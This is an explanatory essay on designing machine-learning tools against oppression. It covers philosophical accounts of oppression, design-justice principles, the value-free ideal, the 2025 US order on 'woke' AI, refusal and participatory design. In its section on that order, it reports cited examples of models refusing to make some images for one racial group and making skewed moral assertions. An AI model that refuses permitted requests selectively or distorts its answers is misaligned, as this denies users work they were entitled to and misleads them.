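# Designing machine-learning tools against oppression: technical routes, non-technical routes and their limits

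## What oppression is and what it means to design against it

Machine-learning software learns to do a task from examples, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Landlords, employers, courts and border agencies use machine learning to sort people, and many researchers look for and try to correct cases where the sorting treats some groups worse than others. A smaller number of researchers start with an injustice, such as racism in housing or violence against women, and ask what software, if any, would help the people who suffer it to change their situation. This is anti-oppressive design, whose stated aim is to reduce a named oppression, both in what designers make and in how they make it.

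The aim of designing against oppression is only as clear as the meaning of "oppression". The word used to mean the tyranny of a ruler or conqueror. The social movements of the 1960s and 1970s widened it to mean systematic disadvantage that institutions, norms and practices impose on members of a social group, whether or not anyone intends it. This work uses the wider sense. Philosophers who write about oppression mostly accept something like this definition, but they disagree about what else must be true for the word to apply. Designers who follow different philosophers may therefore build and measure different things.

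### Three accounts of oppression

In *Oppression*, the feminist philosopher Marilyn Frye (1983) compares the situation of women to a birdcage, which has become the best-known image of oppression. Someone who inspects the wires one at a time cannot see why the bird does not fly around them, because the wires confine it by the way they connect. Much of the cage consists of double binds, situations in which every option carries a penalty. For example, a woman who is expected to smile goes unnoticed if she does, but if she does not, she may get a reputation for being difficult and lose her job.

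Frye argues that a barrier can make someone suffer without oppressing them. She imagines a rich playboy who breaks a leg skiing at Aspen and waits for hours in a blizzard. He suffers, but good surgeons repair the leg and no other barriers confine him. To judge whether a barrier is oppressive, Frye therefore asks who builds and maintains it, whose interests it serves, whether it is part of a structure that confines some group, and whether the person who runs into it belongs to that group.

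Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher, doubted that one description could fit every oppressed group. Young (2014), in *Five Faces of Oppression*, a chapter that goes back to her 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, names five conditions, any one of which is enough:

- Exploitation: the results of one group's labour go steadily to another. In most of the world's farming, Young writes, men take to market what women have produced, and often keep the entire income.
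- Marginalisation: the system of labour has no use for a whole category of people. Many old people have enough to live on and still have no part in any activity that others recognise.
- Powerlessness: people take orders and rarely have the right to give them, as is usual for workers outside the professions.
- Cultural imperialism: a dominant group's experience passes for the norm. Khader, in *Why is Oppression Wrong?*, gives the example of institutions that treat people with white features, hair and speech as more credible and more employable.
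- Violence: attacks fall on people because of their group, as when strangers harass a gay man in the street. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young’s Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) explains, Young counts the shared knowledge of being a possible target as part of the harm.

The list covers more than a shortage of goods. A welfare office can feed people and still leave them under the arbitrary authority of officials who claim to know what is good for them. Young also doesn't think oppression requires an oppressor. Most of the people who maintain these arrangements are just doing their jobs, although for every oppressed group, another group is privileged as a result.

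*Oppression by Choice* (Cudd, 1994), by the philosopher Ann Cudd, sets a stricter test with four conditions, all of them required: people suffer harm, whether or not they recognise it; they suffer it as members of a group that can be identified without mentioning the oppression; someone benefits, or believes they do; and coercion or force puts people in the situation. Cudd's 2006 book, *Analyzing Oppression*, keeps these elements. Its short definition, quoted in a review of the same title (Sample, 2007), is "the existence of unequal and unjust institutional constraints".

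Coercion is the most important of Cudd's conditions for oppression. The philosopher Michael Levin had argued that an arrangement oppresses nobody if it follows from people's own preferences, so women who choose child-rearing over a career also choose the lower income. Cudd answers that a choice can be both rational and coerced when institutions withhold options that a person ought to have had. She also thinks Young's list is too broad. By Young's standard, a white, male, upper-middle-class college basketball player would count as oppressed because his university exploits him, profiting from his games under rules that deny him a share. Cudd finds this implausible. Young could reply that her five conditions describe groups, and that well-off white athletes are hardly an oppressed group.

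Khader explains what makes oppression wrong in terms of equality, rather than the lost freedom that Frye's cage suggests. Social structure, meaning the lasting arrangement of institutions, rules, resources and habits within which people act, restricts everyone; boys learn a gender role as surely as girls do. If restriction were what made oppression wrong, those who gain from the structure would be its victims too. A tool that gives people one more option does well by the standard of freedom, but to promote equality it also has to narrow the gap in standing between groups, which is harder to do and much harder to measure.

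### A hard case: short men

Sample asks Cudd to consider shorter men, a case that helps distinguish oppression from things that resemble it. People see shorter men as less competent and authoritative than taller men, bully them more, and pay them less.

A man's height is a matter of luck. An interviewer who reads height as competence has a bias, which is a skew in judgement that a model can have too. Paying a shorter man less for the same work is discrimination, which is a way of treating someone. It is less clear whether short men are also oppressed. They come close to meeting Cudd's conditions: they suffer harm, anyone can identify them by sight, taller rivals get the jobs, and they can't opt out of the group. Cudd replies that only groups facing social consequences count, but Sample points out that this still leaves a very large number of groups. Sample suggests ranking oppressions by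 how severe and pervasive the harm is.

Frye's question about the rest of the cage seems to give a firmer answer. Housing, policing and schooling have not confined short men as they have Black Americans. The pay gap is one barrier, perhaps several, with few others around it. This difference affects what a technical repair can achieve. If a hiring model marks down short men, correcting it removes most of the disadvantage they face at that point. Correcting the same model for Black applicants leaves in place the segregated neighbourhood, the underfunded school and the arrest record that shaped the application.

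A person can be privileged in some ways and disadvantaged in others, as a short white man may be. Intersectionality is the claim that oppressions such as racism and sexism combine, so that people subject to several face harms that no single one explains. A model's test results can therefore look acceptable for women as a whole and for Black people as a whole, but not for Black women. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) traces the idea of intersectionality to Black feminists in the United States: the Combahee River Collective, which wrote of "interlocking systems of oppression"; Patricia Hill Collins, who wrote of the "matrix of domination"; and Kimberlé Crenshaw, who coined the term "intersectionality".

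### The machine learning involved

Suppose a tenants' union wants to find the 100 complaints about heating cut off in winter among 1,000 sent to a city office. Volunteers read a few hundred older complaints and mark each one "heating" or "other". The older complaints are the training data, and the marks are the labels. A program then repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to make a quantity, called the objective, as small or as large as possible. Here the objective measures how far the program's guesses differ from the volunteers' labels.

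The result is a classifier, a model that scores how well each new complaint fits the category. The union picks a threshold and accepts every complaint that scores above it. Suppose 100 complaints concern heating, and the classifier accepts 120 complaints, including 90 of those 100. Its precision, the share of accepted complaints that are correct, is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Its recall, the share of heating complaints that it accepts, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. With a higher threshold, it might accept only 60 complaints, 57 of them correct, which raises precision to 95% and lowers recall to 57%. Calculation can't settle which threshold is better, because the lower one has volunteers read 30 irrelevant complaints and the higher one leaves 43 cold households off the list.

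Human judgement also enters through the choice of labels and objective. If the union used a city clerk's past decisions as labels, the classifier would learn to decide as the clerk did and to ignore whatever the clerk habitually ignored. An objective based on overall accuracy can hide failures on a small group. If 50 of the 1,000 complaints are in Spanish, a classifier that gets all of them wrong can still be 95% accurate.

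A large language model is a much bigger system that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can write, summarise or classify in response to instructions in ordinary language. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples so that it does one task better. Small organisations can often afford fine-tuning because someone else has already paid for the more expensive initial training.

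### A scanner with two buttons

Ordinary technical choices of this kind can disadvantage a group even when nobody wishes it harm. In the introduction to *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock (2020), a transgender and nonbinary design scholar, describes going through security at the Detroit airport in June 2017. The operator of the body scanner selects male or female for each traveller, and the system highlights any area where the body's contours differ too much from a statistical norm for that sex. If the operator selects female, the scanner highlights Costanza-Chock's groin; if male, it highlights the chest.

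When the scanner highlights something, an officer searches the traveller by hand. Agency policy requires an officer of the gender the traveller presents as, and makes no provision for someone who presents as neither. On this occasion, a male officer loudly volunteered, but his colleague at the scanner stopped him. After a discussion in front of the queue, she did the search herself.

The scanner's designers chose two categories, a set of reference bodies for each, and a threshold for how much departure counts as suspicious. Together these choices create a double bind in Frye's sense, because either button leads to the search. The same system affects other travellers differently. Costanza-Chock cites reporting on Black women whose hair officers search, and mentions Sikh men and Muslim women who cover their heads and disabled people who use prostheses. The case also illustrates intersectionality,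 since Costanza-Chock, who is white, a US citizen and on the staff of a famous university, expected embarrassment at the scanner but had no reason to fear deportation.

On Cudd's account, the scanner's engineers were probably not oppressors, since she keeps that word for people who know the results of their actions. But they still took part in an oppressive practice, which is more useful for a designer to know. The evidence is one traveller's account, with no error rates, so it shows how the disadvantage arises but not how often. A scanner is also only one barrier. To call it oppressive, one has to connect it to the other institutions that allow for just two kinds of body, as Costanza-Chock goes on to do.

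### From social work to computing

The term "anti-oppressive" comes from social work. Social workers have an awkward place in Young's argument because they are among the officials who decide what dependent people need. Anti-oppressive practice means recognising that power and using it against the disadvantage their clients face. The University of Northampton's teaching page *Anti-Oppressive Practice* opens with ways people "discount" an uncomfortable problem. The most basic is to deny that the problem exists, by claiming that society is fair and that those who do better are smarter or work harder.

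Thomas Smyth and Jill Dimond brought the term into computing in 2014. The Nexus of Privacy's *Gender HCI, Feminist HCI, Post-Colonial Computing, Anti-Oppressive Design, and Design Justice* describes the approach as attending both to the values in a technology's design and to the environment in which people build and study it. An app for low-paid workers would fail on the second count if its makers relied on badly paid labour to produce it.

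In *Social Justice-Oriented Interaction Design*, Dombrowski, Harmon and Fox (2016) present a related programme as an orientation that can guide a whole career, and distinguish it from methods such as participatory design, in which the people affected share in the decisions. Their six goals are transformation, recognition, reciprocity, enablement, distribution and accountability, and they ask designers to accept conflict, examine their own position and be open about their politics. One of their examples involves no software. Portland offered community groups grants for greener streets. Nobody had designed the scheme to exclude underserved neighbourhoods, but nearly all the applications came from a few affluent areas, where residents had the time for the paperwork and the contacts to hear about the grants. The city then began to seek out underserved neighbourhoods itself.

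Activists were working along similar lines. In 2015 thirty designers, artists, technologists and community organisers met at a workshop in Detroit to draft shared principles, and the Design Justice Network published the result in 2018. By 2020 more than three hundred people and organisations had adopted it. The ten principles commit them to:

1. use design to sustain, heal and empower communities, and to seek liberation from oppressive systems;
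2. centre the voices of those whom the outcome directly affects;
3. put a design's impact on the community before the designer's intentions;
4. treat change as something that emerges from an accountable, accessible and collaborative process;
5. see the designer as a facilitator rather than an expert;
6. treat everyone as an expert on their own experience;
7. share design knowledge and tools with communities;
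8. work towards sustainable results that communities lead and control;
9. work towards solutions that exploit nobody and reconnect people to the earth and each other;
10. look for what already works locally before seeking anything new.

The scanner example illustrates the third principle. The tenth allows a project to conclude that a community needs no new technology. However, the document is a loose standard because it gives no way to tell whether a project that signed up to the principles has followed them.

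Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein did something similar for data science in their 2020 book *Data Feminism*. Its seven principles are that people who work with data should examine how power operates, challenge it, rethink binaries and hierarchies, value emotion and the body, keep data in context, draw on many perspectives, and show whose labour the work depends on. The scanner's two buttons are an example of a binary to rethink. One way to challenge power is to collect counterdata, which activists or communities gather on what official bodies fail to count. When Klein and D'Ignazio extended the principles to AI in 2024, they proposed two more, on environmental impact and consent. They also gave economic power a larger place, because they judged that corporations had by then captured almost all AI research.

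### Diagnosis, alternatives and a way to get there

Mitra (2025), in *Emancipatory Information Retrieval*, applies the aim of designing against oppression to search engines, recommender systems and the chatbots that now answer people's questions. Mitra defines emancipatory information retrieval as studying and building ways of finding information that work against every form of human oppression, as part of wider collective struggles. Its plan of work comes from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who gave emancipatory social science three tasks: to diagnose and criticise the world as it exists, to envision viable alternatives, and to supply a theory of transformation. Wright likens these tasks to explaining why to leave a place, where to go and how to get there.

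Mitra is most specific about the harms, which include surveillance, stereotyped portrayals, concentrated ownership, and search results that bury the voices of marginalised groups. Mitra deliberately doesn't describe a particular alternative future, and asks instead for shared processes in which people could imagine one. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (2026) takes up that request with a method modelled on that of the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, which entrusts communities with imagining and building the alternatives.

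Wright's last task is the one a software project can most easily skip. Mitra wants researchers to write down a theory of change, an explicit account of how their work is supposed to lead to a social result. For a machine-learning tool, it needs at least four links: the tool works, people use it, its use changes decisions, and the changed decisions change people's conditions. Precision and recall are evidence only for the first link. The links are a useful test for any project that claims to reduce oppression, because the social result is unproved if any of them breaks.

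### How the aim differs from removing bias and from "AI for social good"

Tenant screening shows how designing against oppression differs from reducing bias. Screening services in the United States rate prospective tenants on eviction records, arrest records and credit scores, and Klein and D'Ignazio argue that these data carry the racism of the housing system into the rating. A researcher who wants to remove bias would adjust the model until it satisfies a fairness metric, a formula comparing how it treats groups. The landlord would still have ratings of the tenants, and the tenants would still know next to nothing about the landlord. Klein and D'Ignazio would rather build tools for tenants, such as one that shows a landlord's history of unfair evictions or neglected repairs. The two aims are compatible, and an applicant looking for a flat this month may gain more from the corrected model.

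"AI for social good" differs in another way. It selects projects for their worthy subjects and usually leaves open what "good" means and who decides. The workshop that led to the Design Justice Network aimed to move beyond this approach, on the ground that good intentions do not stop designers from reproducing inequality. Mitra makes the same criticism of "for good" sessions at research conferences. After discussions prompted by an early version of Mitra's paper, the European Conference on Information Retrieval changed the topics in its 2026 call for one such track. The new call listed outcomes such as racial and disability justice, where earlier calls had listed properties of systems such as fairness and accessibility. It also required authors to discuss their theory of change. It is too early to say whether this will change what researchers build.

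Naming an oppression also makes a project's goal easier to define and verify. Dombrowski and colleagues concede that social justice has no agreed definition and no agreed way to verify it, and the concept was still contested ten years later, as the title of *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human–computer interaction* (2026) shows. A goal such as "Reduce wrongful evictions of Black tenants in this city" is narrower, and people can see when a project fails to meet it.

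Jacobs and Carey (2021) report in *Designing Against Oppression* that many designers still ask how these ideas apply to their daily work, and they answer with a framework of five kinds of activity. *Resistance Technologies* (2025) argues that existing frameworks explain how to design and why, but seldom what to build, which is what an engineer who already accepts the values most wants to know. Another framework would hardly help with that. The same objection could be made to Mitra's refusal to describe a particular future. One reasonable defence is that a designer who arrives with the answer has already taken the decision away from the community, but somebody still has to decide which problem to take on and whether software has any part in solving it.

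## Taking a side and deciding whether to build anything

Anyone who designs against oppression first has to say which group suffers it, which institutions or habits keep it going, and why it is unjust. These are partly political judgements, and many scientists believe researchers should keep such judgements out of their work. Philosophers call this belief the value-free ideal.

Careful defenders of the value-free ideal accept that values guide what people study and which experiments they refuse to run, so a researcher may study evictions out of anger at landlords. They object only when researchers let that anger influence their judgment of what the evidence shows. They have good reasons to object, because people who want a particular result tend to find it, and a finding is most useful in a political dispute if both sides can rely on it. Also, nobody elected researchers to settle moral questions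 for the public. The ideal therefore allows researchers to choose an oppression to work on. The dispute is about whether values should influence how they then pick labels and thresholds and report results.

### Two replies to the value-free ideal

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner made what philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner noted that we want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

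The tenants' union that sorts heating complaints has to make the same kind of judgement. At the lower threshold, its volunteers read 30 irrelevant complaints and miss 10 cold households. At the higher one, they read 3 irrelevant complaints and miss 43 cold households. Suppose that missing a household is *w* times as bad as reading an irrelevant complaint. The total harm is then 30 + 10*w* at the lower threshold and 3 + 43*w* at the higher, so the lower one is better whenever *w* is more than 27/33, or about 0.8. The value of *w* can't be determined from data, and a programmer who maximises accuracy has set it to 1, perhaps without noticing.

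Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. A programmer who followed Jeffrey would give the union a list of scores and let it choose the threshold. This is good practice, but some value judgements are made before there are any scores. If a tenant writes that the flat is freezing and the window won't shut, a volunteer has to decide whether that counts as a heating complaint, and the model learns from the answer.

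Heather Douglas, who revived the argument from inductive risk in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), argues that values may affect how much evidence is enough but may never replace evidence. On this view, the union may lower its threshold because cold homes are dangerous, but it may not report 100 cold households if it has found 60.

*Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026) summarises feminist standpoint theory as the view that marginalised social positions offer unique perspectives on power and knowledge. For example, a cleaner usually knows more about an employer's household than the employer knows about the cleaner's. Most standpoint theorists add that this advantage isn't automatic, and that people gain it by working through their experience together.

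Raman and her co-authors describe a data-science course in which they had to predict insurance risk from medical records. The assignment told students to begin by removing people whose records were far from the statistical norm, and the three recognised themselves among the people labelled as noise. A discussion question acknowledged that the removal could harm such groups, but everyone still used the cleaned data because the automatic grader accepted nothing else.

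Anyone could check what the students noticed by training the model with and without the removed records and comparing its errors for, say, disabled patients. Their account is a recollection and includes no such test, but it shows how people affected by a system may, from their standpoint, suspect a fault that its builders have no reason to look for. Ordinary evidence can then show whether they are right.

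In *Continuous Subject-in-the-Loop Integration*, Roewer-Despres and Berscheid (2020) call neutrality an illusion that endorses the status quo. They have a point about models trained on past decisions, since a model trained on a biased clerk's decisions will reproduce the bias unless the programmer corrects for it. But the claim seems too strong in general. An eviction count can be accurate whatever the politics of the person counting, and tenants' groups need accurate counts more than most people do.

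### The US order against "woke" AI

These replies show that a researcher may take a side, but the researcher could still pick the wrong one. Other people may reject the diagnosis altogether, as the United States government has. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which sets conditions on the large language models that federal agencies buy.

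Trump's stated reason is reliability: Americans will depend on AI to learn and to find information, and social agendas built into a model can distort its answers. The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most destructive of these agendas, and puts several different things under that name. They include distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how races and sexes appear in a model's output, and discrimination. They also include concepts such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Trump gives three examples, without naming the models:

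- Asked for pictures of popes, Vikings or the Founding Fathers, one model gave them a different race or sex.
- Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races.
- A third asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

The order lets agencies buy only models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids manipulating answers in favour of "dogmas such as DEI". It also forbids developers from deliberately encoding partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can make these judgements visible by disclosing, for example, the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model.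 A vendor that breaks the terms and doesn't correct the breach can lose the contract and have to pay for the model's removal. The order doesn't apply to what companies sell to other customers.

The complaint about historical pictures is fair. A user who asks what the Founding Fathers looked like should get an accurate answer, and no project in this field depends on giving a false one. Systemic racism is different because it is a claim about how institutions produce unequal results, which evidence can support or undermine in a particular case, such as tenant screening. Calling the concept a distortion before looking at the case is itself a political judgement.

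The order's critics disagree about what is wrong with it. *Information Access of the Oppressed* describes it as strong-arming AI companies into adopting the administration's ideology, and compares it to a Chinese technical document that tells developers to keep their models from violating "core socialist values". The comparison is only partly fair, since the Chinese document covers every generative model in the country, while the American order covers government purchases.

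Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, welcomes the aim of nonpartisan AI but doubts that the government means to enforce it. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that vendors evaluate their own models, that users' complaints usually go to the vendor, and that existing contracts may escape scrutiny. A coalition that included Hickok's group had warned officials about Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, but the administration kept expanding Grok's use.

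The order was still in force in late 2026, but agencies were using different wording to apply it. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), told agencies to write both principles into new contracts and to update their purchasing rules by 11 March 2026. His version of the neutrality principle omits "such as DEI". The guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

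The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, then drafted a standard clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of it, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, mostly drops that phrase and the ban on ideological judgements, and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. A formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The Pentagon took a firmer line in a memo of 20 October, which says compliance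 with the White House directives is mandatory and supplies template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The order doesn't cover most projects against oppression, because a community group that trains a small classifier isn't selling a language model to an agency. (Cuts to research funding are a separate pressure.) Even so, the dispute suggests two habits for any designer. One is to state the aim openly so that users know what they are getting, as the order requires of vendors who encode a judgement. The other is to put the diagnosis in a form that opponents can check. Someone who dislikes the phrase "systemic racism" can still test the claim that landlords in a city evict Black tenants without lawful notice more often than white tenants who owe as much. Agreeing on the figures would narrow the disagreement, though people might still differ about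 what justice requires.

### Divided communities and self-appointed liberators

People inside a community also disagree with one another. Russo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Research and Practice Through Conversation*, describe three years of interviews by researchers with quantitative training with more than 20 practitioners, among them social workers, a lawyer and a former government minister. They conclude that practitioners in the same field may hold opposing views and that researchers should listen to several. They also note that part of the work is defining "the community", whose members may not share experiences or opinions. A designer who consults one organisation learns that organisation's view and takes its side in any local dispute, perhaps unknowingly.

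Designers may also impose their own politics on the people they mean to help. *Information Access of the Oppressed* criticises the idea of the technologist as liberator, a well-meaning expert who works out what a marginalised community needs and provides it. The criticism comes from Paulo Freire, who wrote that liberators who leave the oppressed out of their own liberation treat them "as objects which must be saved from a burning building". Standpoint theory doesn't support this approach either, because it gives weight to what marginalised people know, not to what a sympathetic engineer assumes on their behalf. The usual answer is to share decisions with the people concerned, although this brings its own difficulties. They have to be involved early, because once the designers have settled on an app, the community can only discuss what kind of app to build, not whether to build one.

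### Whether a tool is the right response

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) describes five traps for people who try to make machine learning fair. Two are especially dangerous at this stage. One is the framing trap, which means leaving out part of the system that decides whether the outcome is fair. For example, some American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. A developer can test whether the scores treat Black and white defendants alike, but judges may follow the score for some defendants and overrule it for others. The fairness of the decisions then depends on the judges, whom the test leaves out.

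The solutionism trap is overlooking that the best solution may involve no technology. The risk is greatest where people still disagree about what would be fair, because building a model requires choosing one answer, and those people may then be left out of the rest of the debate.

Eric Baumer and Six Silberman had raised the same possibility in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), which they addressed to a field whose papers usually end with advice on what to build. They offer three questions:

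1. Would something with less technology, or none, work equally well?
2. Might the technology do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve?
3. Does it solve the problem, or only a version of the problem that a computer can handle?

In 2020, Solon Barocas and colleagues organised a conference session, *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, that treated designing, building and deploying as three separate points at which people can stop. A team that has already built a model can still decide not to deploy it.

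Even people who care about whether to use AI at all can easily forget to ask. Roewer-Despres and Berscheid revisited their earlier framework for holding AI systems to account. It let people challenge a system's decisions once it was in use, but gave them no chance to question whether anyone should use AI in the first place.

Often a group needs something much simpler than a model. "Most people don't need ML; they just need Excel," says one co-author in Russo and colleagues, who found that many of the organisations they met were short of money, software and technical know-how. They suggest that researchers volunteer for office work such as setting up spreadsheets and databases, partly because it shows them how the organisation works before they propose anything more ambitious. They chose whom to interview, sometimes through personal contacts, and report their own impressions without counting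 how many groups needed what. But the remark is somewhat more credible because their training would incline them to recommend a model.

### Better face recognition for Black faces

A technical improvement for a marginalised group can be possible and still be a doubtful idea. One example is the seemingly obvious repair of making police face-matching programs work equally well on Black faces. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Police use a different kind of program, which matches a face against a database, and a false match may lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

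The objection to improving face recognition for Black people is that it would also make the systems more useful for watching them. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, cite the worry that better recognition may make state violence worse. They connect this worry to a wider criticism of inclusion as a goal, because people can also be included in harmful systems.

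Suppose a police force runs 1,000 face searches a year and 5% of them, or 50, point to the wrong person. A better program cuts the error rate to 1%. If the force still runs 1,000 searches, 40 fewer people come under false suspicion each year. But if officers now trust the program and run 10,000 searches, it points to 100 wrong people, twice as many as before. Correct matches can also do harm, because a program that reliably identifies everyone at a protest may frighten people away from protesting.

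The improved program also needs more photographs of Black faces. Russo and colleagues cite reports that contractors for technology companies offered people on low incomes, including homeless people and students, money for photographs of their faces, and that the contractors had instructions to deceive them if necessary.

The invented figures show only that the harm depends on how police use the program as well as on how accurate it is. The same objection doesn't apply to making a phone better at recognising its Black owner. For police searches, a designer would want to know what limits the number of searches and what an officer must do before acting on a match. If there are no such limits or requirements, the case for refusing to improve the program is strong. But refusing can also do harm, because a force that uses the old program anyway will go on accusing the wrong people, and more of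 them will be Black.

### Refusal

In this field, refusal means a reasoned decision not to build, supply data to or use a system. Taylor and colleagues studied people who refuse to use systems or supply data to them. In spring 2024 they interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States about generative AI. The artists worked in forms from fan fiction to ceramics, and only one made a living mainly from art. Eight never used generative AI and six used it rarely. Nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it.

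Many of the artists objected that companies had trained their models on artists' work without asking, and that employers would use the models to pay artists less or replace them. They also valued art as a link between people, often as a gift to a friend, and thought generated images lacked this. Better datasets would not satisfy all of them. One said that asking for consent would make the technology much more ethical, but still worried that a model trained on an artist's work might serve purposes the artist would hate. Adding more queer art to the training data to "include" these artists would give them what they are trying to avoid.

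Their refusal took effort and had drawbacks. One artist had stopped putting work online and showed it only in person, which protects the art but shrinks its audience. Fan-fiction writers put notices on their stories asking companies not to train on them, though the artist who described the practice doubted the notices would stop anyone. Artists also tried to spot generated pictures and expose the people who posted them. Some of the accusations were false, so illustrators began to record themselves drawing in case they had to prove the work was theirs.

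Few of them rejected the technology completely. One used it for chores such as editing pitch letters, and several liked the strange, glitchy pictures that early models made. The researchers had invited people with positive or negative attitudes, but mostly sceptics replied, so the study can't show how common refusal is among queer artists. It also provides no evidence that refusal has changed what any company does.

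Sramek and Yatani (2025), in *Research as Resistance*, agree that academics should sometimes take a stand by refusing to engage with a technology, but warn that refusing often leaves the discussion to uncritical voices. They would rather researchers stay and question the technology's assumptions, report its harms alongside its benefits, and raise the alarm when they find a serious risk. This seems right when critics inside the field can still influence the result, but is less persuasive when their presence mainly helps a company look responsible.

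### What computing can do besides solve the problem

A computer scientist who decides not to build a solution may still be useful. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe et al., 2020) describes four ways computing can contribute without claiming to fix a social problem.

- As a *diagnostic*, it measures the problem. Researchers can send a hiring system applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count the replies. A measurement can't make anyone act on it.
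- As a *formaliser*, it makes institutions spell out what they want. A welfare office that commissions a score for "need" has to define need, and the public can then dispute the definition. The danger is that officials will drop whatever is hard to write down.
- As *rebuttal*, it shows that a technical proposal can't work. In 2017 the US immigration agency wanted software to predict which visitors would contribute to society and which might commit crimes. Fifty-four experts wrote that no computational method could do this reliably, and the agency dropped the plan the following year.
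- As *synecdoche*, in which a part stands for the whole, it gives people a new way to see an old problem. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is about software in public services, but many of its readers learn how American welfare offices have long treated the poor. They may also come away thinking that the software is the whole trouble.

A rebuttal can be a public refusal, and a diagnosis may give campaigners a reason to demand a change in the law. Neither requires anyone to run a new system for years, which small organisations often find harder than building one.

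### Following a proposal to its result

A project that does propose a tool needs a theory of change, a chain of effects with four links that runs from a working tool to a change in people's conditions. Each link needs its own evidence, and the result can be no stronger than the weakest link.

Suppose a tenants' union wants to reduce wrongful evictions of Black tenants in a city where landlords file 2,000 eviction cases a year. In 400 of these cases, the landlord never gave lawful notice, but few tenants know that this is a defence. A programmer offers to build a classifier that reads each filing and flags those with faulty notice, so that volunteers can call the tenants and legal-aid lawyers can represent them. The figures in this example are invented.

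| Link | What happens in a year | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tool works | It flags 400 filings, of which 320 really are faulty | A lawyer checks a random sample of flagged and unflagged filings |
| People use it | Volunteers reach 160 of the 320 tenants | Call records |
| Decisions change | Lawyers have time for 60 tenants, and judges dismiss 40 cases | Court outcomes, compared with those of similar tenants whom nobody called |
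| Conditions change | Landlords file again, correctly, against 25 of the 40, and 15 households still have their homes a year later | Follow-up visits and the same comparison |

The programmer could truthfully report precision and recall of 80%. But only 15 of the 400 households with a defence are still at home, and a few of those might have kept their homes without any help. Adding lawyers would help these tenants more than improving the classifier. If the classifier found 380 of the faulty filings, volunteers might reach 190 tenants, but the lawyers could still represent only 60. Twice as many lawyers could represent 120 tenants, and at the same rates 30 households would keep their homes.

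The union also set out to help Black tenants in particular. If volunteers reach white tenants more easily, perhaps because their phone numbers are more stable, the project could help some Black families and still widen the gap between Black and white tenants. The union therefore has to record results by race and ask tenants whether they agree to this.

Baumer and Silberman's first question still has to be answered. A court that receives 2,000 filings a year gets about eight each working day. If checking one for faulty notice takes five minutes, a trained volunteer can check a day's filings in 40 minutes and will probably miss fewer faults than the classifier does. The union could also use its count of faulty filings to campaign for a rule requiring court clerks to reject them, which would protect tenants whom no volunteer reaches. Until it wins that rule, it would do better to spend the programmer's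 fee on another lawyer.

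## Sharing decisions with the people concerned

Somebody has to decide whether a tenants' union spends its money on a classifier or on another lawyer, and the tenants have to live with the result. Participatory design, which gives the people affected a share in such decisions, goes back to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where workers wanted a say in the technology their employers were introducing. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how American companies used similar methods, bringing users into the design of office technology to make better products at lower cost. The users might get better software, but they were unlikely to gain any power. Since people call both approaches participation, it helps to ask who could decide what.

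### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale for this comes from city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme that paid American cities to renew poor neighbourhoods. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens have over the result, starting with the least:

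1. Manipulation: officials put residents on powerless committees and use their names. A neighbourhood council signs a proposal for a service centre costing $2 million a year, then finds that it only refers people to the same old agencies.
2. Therapy: officials treat the residents as the problem. When a father complained that a hospital had sent his sick baby home to die, the local agency's board invited him to child-care classes.
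3. Informing: officials talk and residents listen. In Providence, Black residents objected that four of six new playgrounds would go to the white district, and an official answered with technicalities about costs per square foot.
4. Consultation: officials ask for opinions and promise nothing. In surveys, poor mothers put playgrounds first, but most didn't know what else they could have asked for, such as free health insurance.
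5. Placation: a few residents get seats on a board, where the others can outvote them.
6. Partnership: residents and officials negotiate shared powers, and neither side can change the rules alone.
7. Delegated power: residents have a majority of the seats, or a veto.
8. Citizen control: residents run the programme.

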